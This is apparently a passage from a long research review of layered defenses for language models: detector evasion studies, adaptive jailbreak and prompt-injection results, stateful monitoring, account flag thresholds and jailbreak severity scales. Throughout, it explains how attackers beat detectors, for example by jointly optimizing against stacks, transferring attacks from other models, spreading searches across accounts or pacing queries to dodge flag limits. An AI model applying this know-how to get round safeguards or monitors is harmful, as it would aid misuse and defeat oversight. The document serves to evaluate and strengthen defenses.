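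Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors could evade all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One detector, a second neural network trained to recognize altered images, caught 98% of the altered digits made by an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, and the average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Carlini and Wagner used the original form of joint evasion to get this result. They treated the classifier and its detector as one larger classifier with an extra label for "altered", then attacked the combination with a method that already worked on single classifiers.

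Another detector used the classifier's inner layers as input, much as a probe uses a language model's activations. It caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, but it also flagged 28% of unaltered images. A fully informed attacker beat it with about a third more distortion, which was still too little to see. Keeping the detector secret added little protection, since attacks built against one copy also fooled a second copy trained on different data 84% of the time, or 98% with more distortion.

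One of the ten detectors was already layered. Its designers called it a cascade, but a flag from any stage was enough to reject an image, as with parallel layers. Against the stronger attack, its first stage caught only 62% of altered digits while flagging 37% of normal ones. False alarms accumulated across the stages, so the full detector flagged 92% of normal digits and 98% of normal photographs.

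The partial exception was a detector that ran the classifier 30 times, each time switching off a random part of it, and flagged images on which the answers disagreed. It caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They then worked out why the attack had failed and changed what it optimized, and the new version succeeded 98% of the time. On photographs it needed about five times the usual distortion, so they count this as the only defense they didn't completely break. A failed attack is weak evidence that a defense is safe, since anyone who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a fairly strong defense.

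### Combining weak defenses

Carlini then worked with He and colleagues to test whether several weak detectors combine into a strong one. They tried three combinations against an attacker with full knowledge.

The first, called feature squeezing, simplifies an image by reducing its colors and smoothing it, and flags the image if the classifier's answer changes too much. The two methods are meant to complement each other, since reducing colors removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The second is a set of 21 classifiers for handwritten digits, one general and 20 specialized in particular groups of digits, which have to agree. The third combines three detectors from different research groups as parallel layers.

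| Combined defense | Images | Average distortion, no defense | Average distortion, combined defense | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 4.76 | 3.4 |
| Feature squeezing | Photographs | 0.214 | 0.601 | 2.8 |
| 21 classifiers | Digits | 1.38 | 2.50 | 1.8 |
| Three parallel detectors | Photographs | 0.11 | 0.18 | 1.6 |

Every combination forced attackers to distort images more, but not enough to make the changes obvious. Against both feature squeezing and the 21 classifiers, He and colleagues found a successful attack for every image they tried. Much of the gain from feature squeezing came from color reduction. On digits, fooling the combination took only 23% more distortion than fooling color reduction alone. On photographs it took less, so they measured no benefit from adding the second method.

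To find out why the three parallel detectors gained so little, He and colleagues built attacks against each one separately and tried them on the other two. Attacks on either of the first two detectors fooled the third more than 90% of the time, so the third added almost nothing. Attacks on one of the first two fooled the other only 43% or 51% of the time, depending on the direction, so an attacker who had prepared for just one of them would often have been caught by the other. But the attacker who optimized against all three at once still beat them with a distortion of 0.18. The layers therefore helped mainly against attackers who hadn't prepared for all of them.

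Each of these experiments used only about 100 small images, and the attacker knew every parameter of the defense, which outsiders don't know about Claude or ChatGPT. Carlini and Wagner had also already broken each of the three parallel detectors individually, so the result is little evidence about combinations of strong detectors. The comparison with language models is imperfect too. Jailbreaking is easier than attacking an image classifier in that the attacker can rewrite the whole request instead of keeping the changes small, but harder in that the attacker needs a correct and detailed answer, not just a wrong label.

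Another objection is that two or three defenses are too few. *ATHENA* (2020) proposes combining many weak defenses, each a classifier trained on images transformed in a different way, and argues that they complement each other as their number and variety grow. He et al. tested a set of 21 classifiers, and the result suggests that number alone isn't enough. But all 21 were given the same untransformed image, so the test doesn't show what more variety would have added.

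### Twelve published defenses for language models

Eight years later, Carlini and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere repeated the exercise on language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, against attacks designed for each one. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning and a public contest with more than 500 participants. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

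Four of the twelve were detectors. Nasr and colleagues tested them against prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in an e-mail, web page or other material that a model reads, so that the model acts against its own user. Their automated search got to see each detector's confidence score as well as its decision, and had up to 800 attempts per scenario. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the guarded model:

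| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median attempts to first success | Useful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard looked perfect against the fixed attack but failed in 71% of scenarios against the adaptive one. It was still the strongest of the four, but the model completed only about half as many useful tasks with it in place. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its extra robustness would remain at a threshold customers could accept.

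The fourth column is the closest measure here of how much effort the search takes. Adding a detector raised the median from 13 attempts to between 21 and 46. The median leaves out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so it understates the effort, most of all for PIGuard. The numbers are also too small to show whether the attempts needed to get past the model and the detector add or multiply. Either way, an attacker who could see the detector's score usually needed fewer than 50 attempts.

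The results also depended on the guarded model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a detector and in 49% to 81% with one. Human contestants did better than the automated search. Of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while every scenario had at least one successful contestant.

Nasr and colleagues write that stacking more detectors "does not resolve the underlying robustness problem", and that their attacks still worked when several guardrails were combined. However, their detailed results cover one detector at a time. The four detectors also differ greatly from the systems that guard the most capable models. Three are small classifiers trained on known attacks, and none was tested on jailbreaks. The study is strong evidence that a low success rate against fixed attacks means little, but weaker evidence about how hard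 Anthropic's or OpenAI's stacks are to beat.

### Layered defenses against jailbreaks

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested layers directly against jailbreaks on two small open models. The defense adds cautionary instructions around every request, then has the model reread its own answer in a fresh context and withhold it if it looks harmful. Another language model played the attacker, with up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests.

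| Model | Defense | One fixed attempt succeeds | Adaptive attacker with ten attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layered | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On both models, the layered defense let through the fewest attacks of any defense tested. On Qwen, the fixed test suggested that it stopped 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it stopped only 39% when attackers had ten attempts. On Llama, the figure fell much less, from 82% to 75%. The difference may arise because the second layer depends on how well each model recognizes harm in its own answers.

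An earlier version of this defense shows how evading one detector in a cascade can be enough to evade them all. A classifier scored each request first, and only flagged requests got the extra protection. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of successful attacks. The researchers dropped the classifier and applied both layers to every request.

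In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked a stack of seven safeguards around another small open model. They also attacked each safeguard separately, with an attacker who knew which one it was. Without any safeguard, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time. Six of the seven safeguards each left the rate at 65% or higher, while the seventh, a large classifier that reads both requests and answers, cut it to 3%. Only one of the seven therefore gave much protection against that attacker. A second type of attack then got past the strong classifier 19% of the time, using a thirtieth of the computation.

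Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried to predict how well the whole stack would perform from the results for each layer. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the real stack let through more attacks than predicted. This supports the critics' main practical demand, that companies judge a stack by attacking the whole of it, because testing each layer separately can make the stack look safer than it is.

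### Giving the attacker less to learn from

The difference between 2,000 attempts and a million suggests that hiding which layer refused would strengthen the defense without better detectors. McKenzie and colleagues attacked a layered pipeline they had built from open models. They succeeded on 71% of dangerous questions when they could see which layer had refused, and on 33% when they lacked that access and used attacks transferred from a different pipeline. The best attack that did not adapt to the layers succeeded on none.

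The detectors in that experiment were small, and the questions were all in English and about weapons. The researchers set the thresholds so that the pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests. No commercial service could tolerate that rate, so a realistic version would probably have done worse. Hidden refusals also can't explain all of the fall from 71% to 33%, because the transferred attack came from a different system and took about 15 hours of processor time to develop, compared with 507 for the other attack.

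They make three recommendations to companies:

- Make every refusal look the same, whichever component caused it. The guarded model could write the refusal text itself, for example.
- Remove differences in timing, by running each request through every stage even after an early one has flagged it.
- Keep the detectors private. A company shouldn't release a detector or a close relative of it as an open model or a public moderation service, and should train its detectors on data that outsiders don't have.

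Anthropic's production cascade already follows some of this logic, whether by design or not. It decides on a combined score, so a refusal doesn't show which detector was responsible. But following the advice on timing would mean running every stage every time, which would lose the savings in computation that are the reason for having a cascade. With uniform refusals, honest users also learn less about why a request failed.

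Some evidence indicates that hiding information from the attacker achieves less than the arithmetic suggests. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their attack on 100 requests to the Qwen model with the model's replies hidden, so that the attacker learned only that each attempt had failed. The attack still beat the layered defense on 41 requests, compared with 48 when the attacker could read the replies, and the difference could be due to chance. They conclude that vaguer refusals are unlikely to help much.

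That conclusion probably holds only for weak defenses. A single fixed attempt beat this one about 10% of the time. If ten attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, blind repetition alone would work for 64% of the requests, so feedback could add little. Against a defense that stops all but one attempt in a million, blind repetition would almost always fail, and feedback could determine whether an attacker succeeds. Ten attempts are too few to test that. The replies in this experiment also never showed which layer had acted, which is the information that McKenzie and colleagues want companies to hide.

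Keeping detectors private has a mixed record as well. The transferred attacks on McKenzie and colleagues' pipeline worked a third of the time, and in Carlini and Wagner's image experiments, a copy trained on different data was usually a good enough stand-in for the real detector. Secrecy seems to make attacks harder without removing the weakness.

### Why these critics still recommend layers

Almost none of the researchers who broke these defenses advise companies to remove them. In a summary of their work, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie and colleagues write that defense in depth "remains a sound principle" if companies pay attention to how the components interact and what they reveal. Their pipeline stopped every attack that wasn't designed for it, at least on the most dangerous questions. Even their best attack succeeded less often than a simpler attack on the unguarded model.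 Nasr and colleagues likewise call detectors useful, though limited, because they block unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers.

Layers can also reduce how much an attacker gets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 5,000 adaptive attacks that tried to make models reveal secrets. Combining several defenses that relied on the model's own judgment did not prevent every leak, but the worst leak scored 0.10 for severity, compared with 0.9 or more for each defense alone. An attacker who evades every layer but learns only a fragment has met the first two conditions for joint evasion and mostly failed the third. In the same experiments, a fixed output filter, which doesn't depend on a model's judgment, was more reliable than any of these combinations. Such a filter is easier to build for a known secret than for dangerous knowledge, which a model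 can express in many ways.

Critics and supporters of layered defense both expect a stack to stop most casual attackers and eventually to fall to a good enough expert. They disagree about how much effort each additional layer adds for that expert. Critics expect the total effort to grow slowly as a company adds layers, roughly as a sum, while under the Swiss cheese model it should grow much faster.

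### What would refute this view

To test this directly, researchers would give equally skilled attackers the same information and have them attack detector A alone, detector B alone, and both together, with the total false alarm rate held constant. If A and B each take about ten hours to beat, the critics are right about that pair if beating both together takes twenty hours, and wrong if it takes hundreds. The evidence against them would be especially strong if the attackers could see which detector had refused. Anthropic's bounty programs don't settle the matter, because participants attacked whole systems and never spent comparable time on each layer separately. He et al. ran something close to this test on images and found that the combined defenses still took little effort to beat, but that result may not carry over to a probe and a large classifier around a frontier model.

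The view would also fail for any detector that can't be evaded without ruining the answer the attacker wants. An attacker can evade every detector only if all the conditions for doing so can hold at once, and a designer could try to make those conditions conflict. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes one such attempt, LADE, which reads the probabilities the guarded model assigns to the first token of its answer. To evade it, an attacker has to change those probabilities while still getting the same model to give a harmful answer. LADE's designers attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, and attacked several ordinary detectors with the same computing budget. LADE still flagged 24 of 50 harmful prompts, while the best of the others flagged 11 and the rest at most one each.

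Missing 26 of 50 prompts is a poor result for a safeguard, and the designers say that one attack on one model doesn't establish general robustness. Reading a model's internals doesn't guarantee the conflict either. One of the probes in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack separated ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones well but blocked none of the prompts an adaptive attacker had optimized against it. On a second model, with stronger safety training, the same kind of probe blocked 49%. Refuting the critics would require a much higher block rate, at a false alarm rate low enough for a commercial product, against attackers who had months to work.

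## The case that detectors work only with monitoring and response

An attacker can spend months looking for a way past a detector only if nobody stops the search. People who hold the third view of layered detectors accept that someone will eventually evade any detector, but they point out that the search usually involves many failed attempts, each of which can leave a record. A company that monitors those records can close the attacker's account and repair the weakness before many other people exploit it.

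Some of the best recent evidence for this view comes from a successful attack. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search, which learned only whether each attempt had been blocked, found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. UK AISI concludes that improving the classifiers may not be enough and recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. The accompanying paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, reports that the attack is hard to stop within any one interaction but triggers a relatively large number of flags during the search.

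The companies had exempted the test accounts from bans. UK AISI notes that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. The experiment therefore shows what such a search can achieve when nobody responds to the flags, but not how far an attacker would get if somebody did.

### How evidence builds up on one account

One flag is weak evidence against a user, because harmful requests are so rare that many flags are false alarms. Several flags on the same account can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a detector flags 0.05% of an ordinary user's harmless requests, which is about the share of all traffic that Anthropic's production cascade refused, and the user sends 200 requests a month. If every request has the same independent chance of a flag, the chance of exactly k flags in a month is

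P(k) = C(200, k) × 0.0005^k × 0.9995^(200 − k)

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 200. Adding the terms from five flags upward gives about 7 in 100 million, which is less than one chance in ten million.

The result is very different for a legitimate specialist, such as a virologist or a security tester, whose work resembles what the detector is meant to block. If the detector flags 2% of that person's requests, that person has about a 37% chance of being flagged five or more times in a month. Over a year, nearly every such specialist would reach five flags in at least one month.

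The table applies these rates to an invented service with a million ordinary users, 1,000 specialists and 10 attackers, each sending 200 requests a month. It assumes the detector flags half of the attackers' requests.

| Type of user | Accounts | Share of requests flagged | Accounts with 5 or more flags | Accounts with 10 or more flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.07 | almost 0 |
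| Specialists | 1,000 | 2% | 371 | 7 |
| Attackers | 10 | 50% | 10 | 10 |

If the company closed every account with five flags, it would stop all ten attackers but also shut out 371 specialists. Raising the limit to ten flags would still stop all the attackers and shut out only about seven specialists, but each attacker could fail twice as many times before losing an account.

The figure for ordinary users depends heavily on the assumption that flags are spread evenly. Suppose instead that 1% of users have a hobby or job that gets 5% of their requests flagged, and that the other 99% never get a flag. The average false alarm rate is still 0.05%, but now about one user in a hundred reaches five flags in a month. To work out how many innocent accounts it would close, a company therefore needs to know how false alarms are distributed among users as well as the overall rate.

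### When to act on the signals

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper on the economics of intrusion detection, examines the same decision. It starts from the problem that hackers are a tiny share of users, so acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detection system useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies, which set how long an operator should wait before acting on a signal. A longer wait gives the operator more evidence about the user but gives a real intruder more time to do damage.

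The paper calculates the best waiting time with stochastic dynamic programming, a method for choosing the best action at each point when the future is uncertain. The resulting policy is hard to apply in many situations, so the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" policy, which doesn't plan far ahead. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and outperformed rules that organizations often use, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals.

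The five-flag limit is an m-strike rule, and one of its faults is that it ignores how quickly flags arrive. In the invented service, an attacker reaches five flags after about 10 requests, and a specialist after about 250. If the company instead acted on five flags within a block of 20 requests, it would catch 99% of attackers in their first block. A specialist's chance of reaching the limit in a month would fall from 37% to about 0.04%.

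Real specialists would do worse than that, because their flags tend to cluster. A virologist who spends an afternoon on one blocked topic could easily get five flags in 20 requests. An attacker who knew the rule could slow down or mix in harmless requests. Timing helps separate specialists from attackers, but a person may still need to look at what the account requested.

The right waiting time also depends on the type of harm. If a single answer contains the dangerous information, closing the account afterward doesn't take it back. A cyberattack often takes many steps, so stopping it partway can still protect the target. Monitoring and response should therefore help more against long operations than against short questions.

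### Detecting the search itself

An operator can also look for signs that someone is searching for a weakness, whether or not the detector flags the individual requests. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) applies this idea to image classifiers. An attacker who can't inspect a classifier usually has to send it many slightly different versions of the same image, and ordinary users rarely do that.

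Their defense is "stateful", meaning it keeps a record of each user's earlier queries. A small neural network reduces every image to 256 numbers, giving similar numbers to images that look alike. The defense measures the average distance between a new image and the 50 most similar images in that user's history. If the distance is too small, the operator treats the queries as an attack and cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the defense would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order.

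An attacker loses an account with each detection, so Chen and colleagues measured the defense's strength by how many accounts an attack needed. Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but one needed an average of 288 accounts and the other 6,377. The researchers then designed attacks that disguised the similarity between queries. The most successful worked 76% of the time and needed 97 accounts. Against a simpler defense that compared the images pixel by pixel, it needed only 12.

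They also estimated what an attacker with a single account would need to avoid detection altogether. If the operator kept each query for 100 hours, an attacker who waited for the history to clear before each detection would need 97 × 100 hours, or more than a year, to produce one altered image. Storing the queries for that long would cost the operator at most 14 cents per user per month. If the operator instead kept the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push out the old ones with random images. That would take about 970,000 queries and cost roughly $1,500 at the prices of a commercial image service, compared with about $20 without the defense.

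An immediate ban shows the attacker which query triggered it. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest delaying bans, for example until the account reaches the next in a fixed series of query counts, each 10% higher than the last. The attacker gets up to 10% more queries from each account, so the best attack needs about 88 accounts instead of 97, but each ban reveals less about the detector. The delay does little harm in an image service, but a language model might give a harmful answer to one of the extra queries.

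Later researchers found serious weaknesses in the approach. *Blacklight* (2020), which proposed a rival defense, reported that the original defense detected only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, partly because it cleared its history after each detection. A persistent attacker with several accounts could therefore keep going. Blacklight reduced the success of leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) described adaptive attacks that were much more effective against four such defenses, including Blacklight and the original. The attackers learned how each defense judged similarity and then kept their queries different enough to avoid detection.

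Carlini and Wagner found the same pattern with detectors for single images, so adding a history doesn't make a detector immune to adaptive attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes this weakness to comparing queries one pair at a time, which also causes false alarms when harmless queries look alike. It proposes judging the history as a whole. Harmless repetition would be a problem for language models too, since a programmer fixing a bug may send nearly the same request dozens of times in an hour.

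### What a flagged query costs the attacker

Most research on these attacks counted every query as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that flagged queries should count for much more, since they can lead to slower service or a closed account. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

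where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the system flags, c₀ is the small cost of sending any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag.

One efficient attack in their tests needed a median of 328 queries, of which the classifier flagged 244. Suppose each query costs a tenth of a cent and the operator closes an account after five flags. If a new account costs $5, each flag costs the attacker $1, so the attacker pays about 33 cents for the queries and $244 for the flags. At these prices, the operator could make the attack much more expensive by raising the price of a new account, even without improving the detector.

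The classifier flagged at least half of the queries in each attack that Debenedetti and colleagues tested. They then redesigned the attacks, reducing the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some versions needed only a few times as many unflagged queries as before. Another needed 350 to 1,400 times as many and would be worthwhile only if a flag were roughly 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary query. A company that watched only for flags would miss some of this activity, but hundreds of times the usual traffic could itself reveal the attacker.

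These figures come from image classifiers, and attacks on language models may set off flags at a different rate. Still, the number of flags an attacker sets off before succeeding would be the more useful measure for safeguards like Anthropic's. Bounty programs usually report hours or attempts, which don't show whether an ordinary account would have stayed open that long.

### From a flag to a response

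Monitoring after a conversation can use detectors that would be too slow or too prone to false alarms to block users directly. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should review it. The assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

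On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. That supports the case for monitoring, although the percentages measure agreement with another classifier and so exclude any misuse that both missed.

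A 1% false alarm rate is also high when flags are counted per account. A user with 200 harmless conversations a month would have about a 5% chance of five or more flags in that month, even if the flags were independent. The priority score therefore matters because it lets reviewers start with the worst cases, so accounts don't have to be closed automatically.

Monitoring can stop an operation that the real-time safeguards allowed to start. Zhang and colleagues mention a cyber espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attempt intrusions into about thirty organizations. Anthropic disrupted the campaign in 2025, but only after the attackers had begun trying to break in.

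Repairing a safeguard stops other people from using the same method, whereas closing an account stops only one user. Fable 5 was suspended after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, and Anthropic took about two weeks to train the classifier that brought it back. The model was offline during that time, so the company did not have to defend a running service. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. False alarms can accumulate if a company repairs every gap this way and does not later refine the classifier.

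Some developers leave known gaps open. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier model from the Chinese company DeepSeek worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Better detection of new attacks would not have helped, because the weakness was already public and the company needed to act on it.

Outside researchers can find gaps before criminals do, but they need a way to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that, among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google has argued that fixing such problems takes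 long-term work across disciplines, and that disclosure programs are not the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has both experience of the subject and a professional interest in it.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A company that receives many reports has to decide which to fix first. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Anthropic then published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to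 CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The draft uses four criteria:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth measures how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
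- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is always rated CJS-0. For all others, the sum of the four scores sets a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it.

The rating can also change over time. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it before then would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic's account of the Amazon report suggests a low score for a similar reason: every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, since the report had led the government to restrict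 its product.

The scale fits the case for monitoring fairly well. A jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower for ease of weaponization than one that works on the first try, and it also gives the company more chances to notice the attacker. Discoverability is harder to judge. A technique known only to a few specialists scores low, but it is still dangerous if one of those specialists is the attacker.

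Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to companies grading their own failures, often by rules they don't publish. They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, rate them and notify every affected developer, much as a center at the Software Engineering Institute has done for software flaws since 1988. Later, in November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a shared system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). A shared scale would make companies' reports easier to compare, but it would not by itself make the grading independent.

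### Many accounts, borrowed attacks and privacy

The most obvious way around a limit on each account is to open more accounts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of account-level defenses. How much it matters depends on how many accounts an attacker needs and what each one costs.

In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each company flagged every failed attempt and closed the account at the fifth flag, an attacker would have about a 7% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the first account with Astra and a 25% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. The attacker would need roughly 33 accounts for Astra, or 8 for Gemini 4 Neon, to have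 a 90% chance of getting at least one.

A determined attacker could probably obtain that many accounts, so a five-flag limit alone would not stop them from getting a single dangerous answer. The estimate is rough, because real attempts are not independent and a company may not flag every failure. One harmful answer is much less useful than a universal jailbreak, which may take far more attempts to find. If a search set off 5,000 flags, the attacker would lose 1,000 accounts under the same limit.

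Companies can respond by looking for connections between accounts, as UK AISI's recommendation implies. Accounts that send similar unusual requests may belong to one attacker, even if no single account has many flags. But comparing all users with each other also produces more accidental matches. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* gives the example of a security camera, whose harmless images are all nearly identical. Students working on the same assignment could likewise send a language model many similar requests.

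Attacks prepared on another model are harder to detect because the failed attempts happen where the company can't see them. Chen and colleagues say their defense can't detect an attack built entirely elsewhere, and they suggest combining it with a classifier trained to resist such attacks. In their tests, this training cut the success rate of one transferred attack from 59% to 16% but raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from about 8% to 15%.

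Attackers can also prepare jailbreaks on one language model and use them on another. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast from September 2026, covers jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that then worked directly on leading ones. McKenzie and colleagues' transferred attack beat a pipeline on a third of the questions, which gives some idea of how much this preparation can achieve. An attacker who prepares elsewhere may set off few flags or none, so monitoring would have to detect the harmful use that follows.

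An attacker may also choose a less protected model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how a refused attacker moves from one model to the next until they give up, attract enough attention to be caught, or find a model they can jailbreak. Each company sees only its own part of that search. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the Frontier Model Forum's members already have an information-sharing agreement, and they ask companies to use it heavily and publish how much they use it.

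Privacy limits how much evidence companies can keep. A stateful defense needs a history of past queries, and monitoring for misuse may require people to read private conversations. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by storing a short numerical summary of each image instead of the image, but a reviewer can't judge a user's intent from such a summary. Businesses also send models trade secrets and customer records that they don't want an outside company to hold.

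Anthropic changed its approach for business customers in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, automated monitoring would run on customers' own cloud systems, and Anthropic would analyze some data where there was "substantial evidence" of misuse. This keeps Anthropic from holding most conversations, but it may also make it harder to connect weak signals from different customers, which is the purpose of batch-level monitoring.

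### What data would settle the matter

Researchers could start testing this view by repeating UK AISI's search on accounts that the companies treat like any others, and recording how many flags it raised and accounts it used before finding the first universal jailbreak. If the companies usually stopped the search before then, that would be strong evidence for this view. If an attacker could finish with a few dozen cheap accounts, monitoring would add little against such attacks. The researchers would also need to test attacks prepared on other models, since those set off the fewest flags.

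Companies already hold much of the other evidence. For confirmed cases of misuse, they could publish how many flags the account had before its first harmful answer and how long they took to close the account. If most of these accounts had no earlier flags, attackers would be finding jailbreaks without leaving the trail that this view depends on. Companies could also report how many suspended accounts they restored after an appeal, but this would undercount mistaken suspensions because some innocent users never appeal.

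Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures on the frequency and severity of jailbreaks and how long each company takes to fix them. Those figures would show whether repairs keep up with discoveries. They would be more useful if companies also reported whether the next jailbreak was harder to find after each repair. A company can fix every reported jailbreak within a day and still be no safer if researchers find an equally serious one the next day.

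## What a flag is worth when misuse is rare

Before a company closes an account or retrains a classifier because of a flag, it needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. That likelihood depends on how rare attacks are as well as on the detector's error rates. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated the effect of rarity for an intrusion detection system. The same calculation works for a jailbreak detector with different numbers.

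### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson begins with a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 of the healthy people test positive too, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

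Axelsson then imagines a small computer site with a few dozen workstations and a couple of dozen users. Each day, its machines write about 1,000,000 audit records, which log what users and programs do. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 1 in 50,000.

Bayes' rule turns these assumptions into a precision. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, then

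P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

The left side is precision, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate. On the right, P(I) is the base rate, P(A | I) is the share of intrusions that the detector catches, and P(A | not I) is the false alarm rate. The numerator is the probability of a true alarm, and the denominator is the probability of any alarm.

If 1 in 50,000 events is an intrusion, even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate below 1 in 50,000 for most of its alarms to be real. At Axelsson's target rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms are real. The table follows Axelsson in treating each group of 10 records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day.

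| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision if the detector catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

Missing 30% of intrusions lowers precision slightly, while a tenfold increase in false alarms lowers it drastically. The absence of an alarm gives very little information, because nearly all events are harmless anyway. If a detector never raised an alarm, 99.998% of unflagged events would still be harmless.

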